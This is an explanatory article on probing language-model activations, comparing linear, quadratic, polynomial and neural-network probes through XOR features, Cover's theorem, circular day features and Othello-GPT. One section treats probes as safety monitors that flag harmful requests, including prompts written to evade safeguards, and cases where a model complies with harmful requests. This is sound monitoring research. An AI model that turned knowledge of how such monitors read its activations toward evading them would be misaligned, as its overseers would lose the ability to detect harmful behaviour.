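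In *States Hidden in Hidden States*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) varied the width of their network probes while studying how language models add long lists of numbers without writing out intermediate steps. In 13 + 24 + 41, for example, the model might already hold the total 37 at the second plus sign. The researchers trained a linear probe, a network with ten hidden units and one with a few hundred to read the digits of such running totals from Qwen-72B. Between layers 50 and 65, the linear probe's accuracy fell almost to zero while the networks' accuracy rose sharply. Chen and colleagues inferred that the model was moving from linear to non-linear features. Up to layer 65, the smaller network did nearly as well as the larger one, but in later layers it did much worse, so how far a network outperformed the linear probe there depended on its width.

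A second hidden layer adds creases to a score already creased by the first, so the number of flat pieces can multiply instead of growing by roughly one per unit. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) used three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units to classify statements as true or false. At d = 4096, this probe has 1,090,049 parameters, about 266 times as many as a linear probe.

Researchers can choose a probe's depth by comparing model evidence, the probability that a type of probe gives the observed labels, averaged over the weights it could have. Very flexible probes spread their probability over many possible labellings, so they have the highest evidence only if the flexibility improves the fit enough. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) used this method and found that linear probes seldom had the highest evidence when the labels concerned individual words or the links between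 them. It also found that linear probes can overfit, and that the best ones may need many weights pushed to zero.

Whether non-linear probes outperform linear ones also depends on the model and task. In *More than Correlation* (2023), non-linear probes predicted the geographical coordinates of places from DeBERTa and GPT-Neo activations better than linear probes did, although earlier work on spatial information had found no such advantage.

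Regularisation limits how much of its flexibility a network uses to fit the training data. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) probes for the truth of medical answers and combines two common methods in a 128-unit network. A ridge penalty discourages sharp bends. Early stopping ends training when the score on a validation set, here a tenth of the training data, stops improving.

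### A curve on the linear score

A higher score for the neural network doesn't reveal what kind of bend produced it. One way to find out is to keep the direction that logistic regression found and let only the response along it curve. The researcher computes the linear score s = w·x for examples that played no part in choosing w, and fits a curve such as

log-odds = α + βs + γs² + δs³

This adds only four parameters. Comparing its held-out score with those of the linear probe and the neural network shows how much of the gain comes from that one direction.

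Suppose an activation x equals the number of names in a text, the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 are equally common, and the label is "exactly two names". The average of x is 2 for positive examples and 1.33 for negative ones, so logistic regression gives x a positive weight. It then ranks texts with three names above texts with two and has an AUC of 0.67. The quadratic 0.5 − (x − 2)² is positive only at x = 2, which raises the AUC to 1. A neural network could do no better, so a nonlinear function of one direction accounts for the whole gain over logistic regression.

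A curve that rises and then falls can produce several boundaries, but they are all flat and parallel, so they can't enclose a cluster of points in a circle, for example. If the network does much better than the curve, it is probably using other directions.

The curve can also fail because the linear probe's direction is wrong. When the four XOR corners are equally common, both linear probes give a constant score, so no curve applied to that score can separate the classes, even though a curve applied to a + b separates them perfectly.

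### Quadratic and higher polynomial probes

A quadratic probe adds the squares and products of activations to the weighted sum:

score(x) = xᵀAx + w·x + c

The symmetric matrix A holds the weights for those squares and products. XOR needs only one product, ab, since a + b − 2ab equals 0, 1, 1 and 0 when (a, b) is (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1).

Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, give a condition under which a quadratic boundary is exactly right. If both classes are normally distributed, with covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₀, the true log-odds are quadratic with

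A = −½(Σ₁⁻¹ − Σ₀⁻¹)

If the covariances are equal, A is zero and the log-odds are linear. Otherwise the boundary is generally curved, though a linear probe may still do fairly well.

The main obstacle is size. A full quadratic probe has d(d + 1)/2 + d + 1 parameters, or 8,394,753 at d = 4096. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) fitted one at d = 512 to predict whether a word was singular or plural. It took 44 minutes to train and had an accuracy of 0.917, averaged over the two classes. A linear probe took 38 seconds and had an accuracy of 0.919. At d = 768, Lee and Kondor could not finish training the quadratic probe with their available computing resources.

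Low-rank quadratics are much smaller because they replace xᵀAx with a sum of r products, (u₁·x)(v₁·x) + … + (uᵣ·x)(vᵣ·x), so the probe learns only a few pairs of directions. When Zhu and Khalili trained such probes to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, accuracy ranged from 88.9% to 94.7% depending on the rank, compared with 92.9% for a linear probe. Like the neural network, a quadratic probe can represent any linear probe, so the scores below 92.9% reflect how it was fitted.

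*How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) avoids this problem by fitting in stages. It finds the best linear fit from a feed-forward block's input to its output, freezes that fit, and then trains only a rank-16 set of products on top. Early stopping can leave out the products entirely, so the measured gain can't be negative. The gain was small in every block and unrelated to how much the linear fit missed. A relationship therefore isn't shown to be linear just because a low-rank quadratic adds nothing to the linear fit.

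*Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More* (2024) studies non-linear versions of a different kind of probe, the structural probe. A structural probe applies a linear transformation to the activations for each word in a sentence, then treats the distances between the transformed words as distances in the sentence's grammatical tree. The squared distance is already quadratic in the activations, and the paper adds further non-linearity by applying polynomial, bell-shaped or S-shaped functions before measuring the distance.

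Higher-degree polynomials need even more parameters unless researchers restrict their form. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, use R directions at each degree k from 2 to N and raise the weighted sum along each direction to the k-th power:

score(x) = c + w·x + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ(uₖᵣ·x)ᵏ

With N = 5 and R = 64, each degree above the first adds about as many parameters as a 64-unit hidden layer.

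| Probe at d = 4096 | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 4,097 |
| Logistic regression plus a cubic curve on its score | 4,101 |
| Quadratic of rank 4 | 36,865 |
| Neural network with 64 hidden units | 262,273 |
| Degree-5 polynomial of rank 64 | 1,052,929 |
| Neural network with layers of 256, 128 and 64 units | 1,090,049 |
| Full quadratic | 8,394,753 |

### Polynomial probes as safety monitors

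Oldfield and colleagues designed their polynomials to detect harmful requests from a language model's activations. They train a linear probe and freeze it, then train the quadratic terms and freeze those, and so on up to degree 5. A monitor can then stop after the linear part if the prediction is clear and compute the higher terms only for ambiguous requests. This approach took slightly more computation overall than the linear probe and often performed about as well as the full polynomial.

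The probes were trained on WildGuardMix, a set of about 87,000 labelled examples, including many prompts written to evade safeguards. The table gives their F1 scores on the test set. F1 combines the share of harmful requests that a probe catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Model | Linear | Neural network | Degree-5 polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
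| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial beat the linear probe on every model, but by at most 1.35 points. Validation scores were roughly 10 to 13 points higher than test scores for every type of probe, so the change of data affected scores far more than the choice of probe did. On Qwen3, the polynomial led the linear probe by 1.85 points on validation data but only 0.04 on test data. Gains over the linear probe were larger for some kinds of harm, with accuracy up to 10% higher. Oldfield and colleagues didn't test small datasets, where they expect both polynomials and neural networks to need stronger regularisation.

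### Why polynomials?

Lee and Kondor argue for polynomials because they think a probe's findings shouldn't depend on the coordinates a network uses. A language model's last layer multiplies its final activation vector x by a matrix Λ to get a score for each possible next token. Replacing x with Mx and Λ with ΛM⁻¹, for any invertible matrix M, can change every number in the activation vector but doesn't change the model's outputs.

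They also prove a converse. Suppose two models with final vectors of the same length d give identical scores on every input, one model's final activations span all d dimensions, and both readout matrices have rank d. Choosing the same d independent rows from each readout gives square invertible matrices L and K with Kx′ = Lx, where x and x′ are the two models' activations for the same input. Then x′ = Mx, where M = K⁻¹L is an invertible matrix that is the same for every input. If the readout also adds a constant to each score, the activations can also differ by a fixed shift t, and the conversion is affine, x′ = Mx + t.

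Lee and Kondor require a family of probes to be closed under invertible affine changes. If f(x) belongs to the family, f(Mx + t) must too, for every invertible matrix M and every vector t. Otherwise, a label could appear accessible in one model but not in another that behaves identically.

This requirement alone allows very powerful families of probes, including the set of all continuous functions. To keep the probes simple, they also require the family to be a finite-dimensional linear space of continuous functions. This means that the family contains all sums and multiples of its members, and that every member is a weighted sum of functions from a fixed finite list. The only nonzero families that meet both requirements are the polynomials of degree at most ℓ, for some whole number ℓ. Linear probes are the case ℓ = 1, and full quadratics are the case ℓ = 2.

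The reason is easiest to see with a single activation. Any finite-dimensional space of continuous functions that is closed under shifts contains only sums and products of polynomials, exponentials and sine waves. If the space must also be closed under stretching the axis, it can't contain exponentials, because stretching turns eˣ into e²ˣ, e³ˣ and so on, and no finite list of functions generates all of them. This also rules out sine waves, which leaves only polynomials. Shifting x² by t gives x² + 2tx + t², so a space that contains x² must also contain x and the constants.

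The theorem is a weaker argument against neural-network probes than it may seem. Networks of a fixed width satisfy the invariance requirement, because an affine change of coordinates turns one ReLU unit into another. They fail the other requirement, because the sum of two 64-unit networks may need 128 units. Low-rank quadratics also fail that requirement, since adding two of them can raise the rank, but Lee and Kondor still favour these quadratics because, with a linear part included, they are closed under affine changes of coordinates.

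The result of training a probe can depend on the choice of coordinates, even when the set of functions the probe can represent does not. Lee and Kondor took 29 coordinates derived from Pythia-70m, a small language model, applied 20 random affine changes and retrained each probe after each change. A rank-1 quadratic probe averaged an AUC of 0.985, with a standard deviation of 0.001 across coordinate systems. A neural network with a similar number of parameters averaged 0.848, with a standard deviation of 0.188.

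The proof also covers only the final layer, and researchers usually probe earlier ones. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the symmetry holds there. Some operations in a transformer act on each coordinate separately, and common training methods may also align features with individual coordinates. If so, the axes of the residual stream have some meaning, and a probe that depends on them could be detecting real structure.

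### What a product adds

In one of Lee and Kondor's experiments, quadratic probes did much better than linear ones at predicting whether a subject and a verb agree in number, a label that depends on both words. They trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties on three Pythia models and applied them to both words, which gave 60 scores per pair. They then trained further probes on those scores.

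A linear probe on the 60 scores had AUCs of 0.733, 0.740 and 0.755 on the three models, from smallest to largest. A rank-1 quadratic reached 0.901, 0.930 and 0.955, which is 0.168 to 0.200 higher. The full quadratic reached only 0.819 to 0.872. It probably overfitted, because it had 1,830 quadratic features and 4,000 training pairs, and its AUCs on the training data were at least 0.995.

These gains are not evidence that the models store agreement non-linearly. Lee and Kondor paired each subject with a verb from a different sentence so that the probes couldn't rely on recognizing the sentence. The model never processed the two words together, so it couldn't have represented whether they agreed. The linear probes recovered each word's grammatical number, and the quadratic probe compared them.

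Safety monitors may need to make similar comparisons. Lee and Kondor define a policy mismatch as the XOR of a risky prompt and a refusal, so the label is true when a model complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. A linear probe had an AUC of 0.906 and a rank-1 quadratic probe had an AUC of 0.976 when both were given one score for the prompt's risk and one for refusal.

On natural language, probes gained little from products of more than two features. For labels that require three grammatical properties at once, such as a singular noun that is the subject of its sentence, quadratic probes improved on linear ones by 0.2 to 2.0 AUC points, and cubic terms added at most another 0.1.

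## If the linear probes do as well as the neural network, is the information stored linearly?

Equal scores on new data show that a weighted sum of the activations predicts the label about as well as the neural-network probe. They don't show that the network being probed has a single direction for the label, or even that it tracks the label at all. In a wide layer, flat boundaries can separate examples by many different labels, including some the network has no apparent use for. A few weighted sums can also read a feature whose values lie on a curve.

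### Four studies that found no gap

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama-2 models news headlines and the names of places, historical figures and works of entertainment, and saved the activations at the last token. They used ridge regression to predict each place's location and the date associated with each of the other items. They then trained a neural network with 256 hidden units on the same activations, and R² barely improved for any dataset or model. They took this as strong evidence that the models represent space and time linearly or, more cautiously, that space and time "at the very least are linearly decodable".

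In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) used the same design on addition questions. The numbers had two to ten digits, with 1,000 examples of each length. The probes predicted the base-2 logarithm of a number from the residual stream of LLaMA-2 and Mistral models. A 256-unit network had no clear advantage over ridge regression in squared error, so they concluded that the encoding was linear or nearly so.

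Much of a high score on this task can come from the number's length alone. If the numbers of each length are evenly spread, a probe that detects only the number of digits will reach an R² of 0.99 on the logarithm. But at every layer, the linear probes came within 1% of the true number less than half the time. Zhu and colleagues suggested that the models might encode exact values non-linearly, or might not encode them precisely at all. The tie between the linear and neural-network probes is evidence against any non-linear code that 256 units can learn from 7,200 training examples, but both could miss a more complex code.

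The answer also depends on which label the probe is trained to predict. If a weighted sum of the activations equals log₂ x, a linear probe can predict log₂ x exactly, but it would do worse at predicting x, which is an exponential function of that sum.

For the spatial relations described earlier, Tehenan and colleagues report accuracies of 1.00 for the linear probe at layers 8, 16 and 24, and 1.00, 1.00 and 0.97 for the neural network. They tested the probes on pairs of objects that were absent from training. But each sentence named its relation, as in "The cup is above the table", so a probe only had to detect a trace of one word in the activations. The linear probe also scored 1.00 at all three layers, so the test could not have shown an advantage for the neural network.

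In *MedProb*, Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios (2026) trained probes on a vision-language model's activations at the last token of the prompt to pick the right answer to multiple-choice questions about medical images. Averaged over three datasets, logistic regression was right 81.4% of the time on Qwen3-VL-8B and the neural network 81.6%. On Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, the scores were 81.3% and 80.9%. *MedProb* concludes that the relevant clinical knowledge is largely linearly separable within a single layer.

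Their other measure, macro-F1, gives rare answers more weight than accuracy does. The neural network's macro-F1 was 71.3% on Qwen3-VL-8B and 81.1% on Llama, while logistic regression's was 82.3% and 85.9%. The probes must therefore have made different mistakes, though about the same number of them, so similar accuracies are not evidence that two probes found the same boundary.

### How many labellings can a flat boundary separate?

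A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 explains why a tie on the training data means nothing. Take n points in d dimensions in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on up to d + 1 points. There are 2ⁿ ways to label the points 0 or 1. The number of labellings that a flat boundary can separate, if the probe includes a constant, is

L(n, d) = 2[C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, d)]

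where C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1. For four points in a plane this gives 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two that are missing are XOR and its opposite.

The formula comes from adding one point at a time. Any boundary that separates the first n points gives the new point one label or the other, so every separable labelling extends in at least one way. It extends in both ways if some separating boundary passes through the new point, because a slight shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a fixed point uses up one dimension of freedom, so L(n, d − 1) labellings have this property. Therefore

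L(n + 1, d) = L(n, d) + L(n, d − 1)

and repeated use of this rule produces the sum above.

When n is at most d + 1, the sum contains every possible term and equals 2ⁿ, so a flat boundary can separate the examples however they are labelled. Least squares can also fit every training label when there are fewer examples than weights.

Each layer of LLaMA-2-13B produces 5,120 activations. A linear probe trained on 2,400 examples from such a layer can reach 100% training accuracy even if the labels are random. A sufficiently wide neural network can do the same, so all the probes could tie at 100% training accuracy on labels unrelated to the input.

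Having more examples than activations isn't enough to solve the problem. A flat boundary can still separate exactly half of all labellings when n = 2(d + 1), which here is 10,242 examples. The share drops sharply around that point, from about 99% at 10,000 examples to less than 1% at 10,500.

### What held-out data can and cannot repair

If the test examples are independent of the training examples, a high held-out score means the probe has learned some pattern that also holds for new data and has not merely memorised its training examples.

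The probes may be using a different regularity from the one the researcher had in mind. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined the results on places by predicting locations from the spelling of their names, using counts of short letter sequences and no language model. For places in the world and in the United States, spelling alone reached between half and two-thirds of the R² of Gurnee and Tegmark's probes. The probes closed 63–77% of the gap between the spelling-only score and the best attainable score, so the activations hold a good deal of information beyond the names. For places in New York City, however, the scores were not enough to tell whether the probes were using a map of the city or clues in the wording. In the original study, too, probes tested on boroughs left out of training did only slightly better than chance.

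Comparing a linear probe with a neural network can't show whether the information is stored linearly, because both receive the same activations and can use the same clues. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) instead keeps the decoder fixed, using ridge regression for places and dates, and changes the representation of the entities.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues ran a similar check by replacing every medical image with a blank one and retraining the linear probe. Accuracy for the Llama model fell from 82.4% to 67.2% on one dataset and from 76.0% to 68.4% on another. The images improved the probe's accuracy, but it could answer many of the questions correctly without them.

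The probes may also tie on held-out data because the neural network had too few training examples to learn the non-linear part. Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained on at most 1,000 examples, and the layers of both models have 4,096 activations. By Cover's theorem, a linear probe could fit every training label, which would leave the neural network no training errors to correct with a curved boundary. If the answer depended partly on the product of two activations, the network would have to find that product among about 8.4 million squares and products.

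### Linear probes for a useless label

A linear probe cannot recover a XOR b from the two coordinates a and b alone. In 2024, Sam Marks found that linear probes on a real language model could recover the XOR of two features, even for pairs whose XOR had no obvious use.

Marks took 1,500 statements about cities, such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", and their negations. He put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and their negations and "Bob:" in front of the rest. He then saved LLaMA-2-13B's layer 14 activations on the closing full stop and trained logistic probes on 80% of the examples. These are the 2,400 examples in 5,120 dimensions considered above.

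One label, an XOR, was true if the text began with "Alice:" or contained "not", but not both. Marks chose it because he could think of no reason for the model to compute it. The linear probe was perfect or nearly perfect on the held-out examples. Linear probes did as well on every other XOR he tried, including one for random text that ended in "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed".

Marks also split the statements by whether they contained "not", and subtracted each group's average activation vector from every activation vector in that group. Both groups then had the same average, which prevents a linear probe from learning to detect "not". Linear probes could still read the XOR of "not" with the name, and the XOR of "not" with the truth of the statement.

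A flat boundary can classify three of the four combinations correctly, so the baseline for these results is 75%. Other researchers did not get far beyond it in similar experiments. One used another language model and 100,000 Amazon reviews, again with a name at the front. Probes for the name and the review's sentiment were both over 90% accurate, but the probe for their XOR reached at most 75%. In Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, an XOR probe beat 75% only in the last layer and at one stage of training. Whether an XOR probe is nearly perfect therefore depends on the model and the features.

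Marks fitted only linear probes. Where their accuracy was already near 100%, a neural network could hardly have done better, so all three kinds of probe would have scored about the same. Researchers would usually take that result to mean that the model stores "Alice XOR not" linearly, as though this information were useful to the model's computation.

### How an XOR becomes linear

Let m₀₀, m₁₀, m₀₁ and m₁₁ be the average activation vectors for the four combinations of a and b, and suppose the combinations are equally common. The averages for the two values of the XOR label then differ by

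δ = ½(m₁₀ + m₀₁ − m₀₀ − m₁₁)

If the model adds one fixed vector whenever a is true and another whenever b is true, the four averages form a parallelogram and δ is zero. As shown earlier, neither kind of linear probe can then do better than a constant guess. If having both features moves m₁₁ out of the plane of the other three, the four averages form the corners of a tetrahedron, and a flat boundary can separate them under any labelling, including XOR.

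The displacement can be small. Suppose the first two coordinates are a and b, each 0 or 1, and the third is 0.1 when both are true and 0 otherwise. The weighted sum

x₁ + x₂ − 20x₃

is then exactly a XOR b. If the only noise is in the third coordinate, with a standard deviation of 0.01, a probe with these weights is right 99.4% of the time. The signal is a tenth of the size of either feature, but the noise in its direction is smaller still.

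Interference is one explanation for such a displacement. A model computes many features with the same components, so it may write feature a slightly differently when feature b is also present. For example, an attention head has a fixed total amount of attention to divide among tokens, so if it helps to carry both features, fetching b leaves less attention for fetching a. The XOR signal would then be a by-product of an imperfect calculation rather than something the model needs.

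Alternatively, the model may compute such combinations because they are useful. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind whose remarks prompted the experiments, pointed out that an XOR with "not" could help a model work out the effect of a negation. Early layers might also compute many combinations before the model has determined which ones later layers will need. Marks replied that usefulness was a less plausible explanation for the XOR of "true" and "banana".

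Marks thought a third explanation, between these two, was most likely. Suppose a model has a direction for the basketball player Michael Jordan, which is active when the first name is Michael (a) and the last name is Jordan (b). That direction represents a AND b, which equals the product ab, so the earlier formula for XOR, a + b − 2ab, becomes a weighted sum of the activations.

An arbitrary pair of features is unlikely to have its own AND direction, but many useful features might each correlate weakly with both being present. A probe could add up these weak signals, though Marks found it a little surprising that they would give near-perfect accuracy.

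Marks tested whether having many dimensions was enough to make the XOR linearly readable by shuffling the weights within each of the model's parameter arrays and repeating the experiment. Linear probes could still detect the name and the word "not", but the probe for their XOR did not exceed 75% accuracy, so the number of dimensions alone didn't explain the original result. Another researcher ran a simulation that passed artificial features through ten small random networks. The features' XOR became linearly readable only if the input contained many copies of each feature. Real models often hold features redundantly, so interference remains a possible explanation even though shuffling the weights removed the effect.

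### How prominent are the XOR directions?

Marks worried that XOR directions would stop linear probes from working on new kinds of data. Suppose someone trains a probe for a on examples where b is always false. In those examples a and a XOR b are identical, so the probe has no reason to prefer one to the other. Let a move the activations by ±p along one direction, and let the XOR move them by ±q along another at right angles. The boundary with the widest margin then has weights proportional to p and q, and an example with a true gets a score of

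p² + q²

When b becomes true, the XOR changes sign and the score becomes p² − q². If p and q are equal, the score is zero and the probe does no better than chance.

Probes do not usually fail this badly. In Marks's own data, a probe for truth trained on the "Alice:" statements worked well on the "Bob:" ones, though probes transferred less well from ordinary statements to negated ones. Shah replied that basic features are more prominent than the features derived from them. If p is twice q, the score falls only from 5q² to 3q², and the probe still gives the right answer.

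The data gave this some support. Marks examined the principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, starting with the largest. The word "not" appeared along the first and the name along the third, while their XOR began to appear only from the sixth. Shah expected derived features to be less prominent under either explanation, because interference should weaken as more features combine, and training should devote more of the model's capacity to more useful features.

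Shah also doubted that a model would represent the XOR of every possible set of features. N features form about N²/2 pairs but about 2ᴺ sets. A theorem by Jürgen Forster implies that a layer needs at least 2^(N/2) − 1 dimensions for linear probes to perfectly separate the XOR of every set. With 5,120 dimensions, that is possible for at most 24 features. The theorem still allows linear probes to separate the XOR of every pair, or to separate the XORs of larger sets imperfectly.

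A probe's accuracy is a poor measure of how prominent a direction is. An unpenalised linear probe can compensate for a weak signal with large weights, such as the −20 in the example, so it may be as accurate for a minor by-product as for a major feature. The distance between the two class averages, relative to the overall spread of the activations, is a better measure, and Marks's results are a reason to report it alongside the accuracy.

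### Features on a circle

Some features need more than one direction. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in a circle. This puts Sunday next to Monday, whereas on a straight line they would be at opposite ends.

Number the days k = 0 for Monday to k = 6 for Sunday, and place each at

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

Engels and colleagues call this kind of feature irreducible, because it doesn't break down into separate one-dimensional features that vary independently or never occur together. Here the squares of the two coordinates always add up to 1, so each coordinate restricts the other, however the axes are rotated.

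Linear probes can read both coordinates exactly, since each is a weighted sum of the activations. They can also identify a single day. For Wednesday, the weights cos(4π/7) and sin(4π/7) give a score of 1 on Wednesday, 0.62 on Tuesday and Thursday, and less on every other day, so a cut-off of 0.8 separates Wednesday from the other days. A researcher who trained one probe for each day would get seven accurate probes and might conclude that the model has seven separate features, although all seven weight vectors lie in one plane.

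Other labels for the same seven points give different results:

| Label | Linear probe | Neural-network probe |
|---|---|---|
| Each coordinate on the circle | Exact | Exact |
| Wednesday or not | Perfect | Perfect |
| Weekend or not | Perfect | Perfect |
| Monday, Wednesday or Friday | Cannot separate the classes | Perfect |
| Number of the day, 0 to 6 | R² of 0.66 | R² of 1 |

The neural-network column shows what a wide enough network can achieve. The days in the second and third rows are next to one another on the circle, so a single line can separate them from the rest. No single line can separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday, because other days lie between them. A linear probe also fails to number the days, because the number jumps from 6 to 0 between Sunday and Monday while the position on the circle moves by only one step. The geometry is the same in every row, so whether the probes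 tie depends on what the researcher asks them to predict.

Real activations may hold more than the circle. If each day also has distinctive features, the seven averages can span six dimensions, and by Cover's theorem a flat boundary can then separate any grouping of them. A linear probe might therefore succeed at picking out Monday, Wednesday and Friday even if the model doesn't use that grouping and still represents the days in a circle.

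A model could similarly store places as points on a globe or on a flat map. On a globe, a linear probe could read a place's three spatial coordinates but not its longitude, which jumps by 360 degrees at the date line. On a flat map, it could read longitude. If a linear probe predicts longitude as well as the neural network does, that can help distinguish the two arrangements, but only if the test includes enough places on both sides of the date line.

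### What equal scores support

If both probes do similarly well on independent held-out data, the label can be read from the activations with a weighted sum about as accurately as with a neural network of that size, trained on that amount of data. This is a good reason to use logistic regression to monitor the label on similar inputs. It is also evidence that reading the label doesn't require a curved boundary.

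A tie is good evidence that the information is stored linearly only if the neural network had a fair chance to do better. It had little chance if the linear probes already scored 100%, or if the training set was too small to teach it anything beyond a flat boundary. Detecting a small difference also takes enough test examples. One of the medical datasets had 500 test questions, and logistic regression was right on about 86% of them for both models. That gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a real advantage of a point or two could easily go unnoticed.

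The stronger claim that a network stores features linearly, with one direction for each feature and combinations formed by addition, requires evidence about the directions themselves. Tehenan and colleagues tested this by adding the average activation vectors for "above" and "right" and comparing the sum with the average for "diagonally above and to the right". They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Over four such combinations at layer 24, it averaged 0.40 in the full activation space and 0.99 in a small subspace chosen by principal component analysis, although high similarities arise more easily by chance when there are few dimensions. The linear probe at that layer had an accuracy of 1.00, so perfect linear readout does not require the vectors to add up closely in the full space.

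## If the neural network does better, is the information stored non-linearly?

If the neural-network probe scores higher, it has found something the linear probes missed, but the network under study may still store its features linearly. The difference in scores can arise in at least three ways. The label may combine two features that the network stores along separate directions. The network may use a code that is itself nonlinear, such as distance from zero along a direction. Or the activations may retain enough information about the input for the probe to compute the label itself.

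### A transformer that plays Othello

The best-known gap comes from the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A move can flip discs several squares away, and a disc may change colour many times in a game.

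Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. It has eight layers and activation vectors of length 512. Its input was only the list of moves, without the rules or any description of the board. Each move was one of 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start. On new games, its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because a version trained without one of the four possible opening moves still chose illegally only 0.02% of the time.

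Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong at every layer. Probes with one hidden layer got 11.3% wrong after the model's first layer and 1.7% wrong after its seventh.

The list of moves determines the board, so a powerful probe could have worked out the board on its own. To check, Li and colleagues probed an untrained copy of the model, whose activations also carry traces of the moves. The neural-network probe got about 26% of squares wrong on this copy, barely better than the linear probe's 28%. Training had therefore added something to the activations that the neural-network probe could read but the linear probe could not. They concluded that the model's representation of the board appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

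### The same board from the player's side

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes how he came to doubt this. He noticed that some individual neurons fired on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 responded to a white disc on square D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the opposite colours on even-numbered moves. In both cases, D1 held an opponent's disc and E2 held one belonging to the player about to move.

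The model has to predict moves for both players, and the same rules apply to both. If every disc changed colour, black's legal moves would become white's. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on which discs belong to the player about to move, not on colour alone.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled every square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the perspective of the player about to move. They trained linear probes on the new labels and compared them with probes for the old ones. The table gives the percentage of squares each probe got right.

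| Layer | Linear, black/white/empty | Neural network, black/white/empty | Linear, mine/yours/empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 7 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

With the new labels, a weighted sum did better at each of these layers than the neural network had done with the old ones.

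### Colour is an XOR

Let o be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and 0 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if white is about to move and 0 if black is. A disc is black if it belongs to the player about to move and that player is black, or if it belongs to the opponent and the player about to move is white. In other words, exactly one of o and t is 1, so

black = o XOR t

If the model stores ownership and turn along two separate directions, no flat boundary using only those two directions can separate black discs from white ones. Nanda speculated that the neural-network probe had learned to read both features and combine them.

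His probes for odd and even moves support this account. A linear probe trained on the colours at odd-numbered moves alone was nearly perfect, as was one trained on even-numbered moves, and their weights were nearly the negatives of each other. A single probe for all moves needs both sets of weights, which cancel. About half of all black discs belong to the player about to move, as do about half of all white discs, so the two colours have nearly the same average position along the ownership direction.

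A linear probe still gets about 75% of the squares right because it can recognise empty ones. Whether anyone has played on a square is a linear function of the list of moves. In the positions that *How High Is 0.6?* used as a test, about 46% of squares were empty. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would score 0.46 + 0.54/2 = 0.73.

As described earlier, linear probes could read even apparently useless XORs from LLaMA-2-13B. But they couldn't read this XOR from Othello-GPT, even though the model represented both of the values it combines.

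Colour is therefore non-linearly accessible in Othello-GPT, as the gap between the probes suggested, but it was a mistake to conclude that the model's own representation of the board was non-linear.

### Changing the board inside the model

Li and colleagues had also shown that editing the activations changed the model's moves. They picked a square and adjusted the activation vector by gradient descent until their neural-network probe predicted a different state for that square. They then let the model continue, repeating the edit at each later layer. If the edited board allowed N legal moves, they took the model's N most likely moves and counted as errors the illegal moves in that set and the legal moves missing from it. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game could produce, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

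These results made a non-linear representation seem more plausible, since edits guided by a non-linear probe had worked so well. Nanda reports that Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, predicted that the probe was computing colour from an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who had worked on the original study, expected a truly non-linear one.

Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient search with addition. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, they added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the residual stream at each layer. This reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as far as the non-linear method did. To erase a disc, they added the "empty" direction, which reduced errors from 2.73 to 0.02, compared with 0.11 for the non-linear method. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) tested linear edits layer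 by layer and found that they influenced the next move at certain layers. The model apparently started to use the board about halfway through its layers.

Both methods could work because colour is the product of ownership and turn when each is coded as +1 or −1. The turn is fixed on any given move, so changing the ownership value changes the colour. A gradient search on the non-linear probe can therefore succeed by moving the activations along the linear ownership direction. Its success shows that the model uses information about the board, but not that the model stores this information non-linearly.

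Besides the board, Nanda and colleagues found linear directions for whether the latest move had flipped each disc, and subtracting one of these directions reduced errors from 1.69 to 0.49. The model also doesn't always seem to need a complete board. Late in the game, it had often worked out the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could recover every square. Editing the board still worked in these positions, leaving an average of 0.11 errors.

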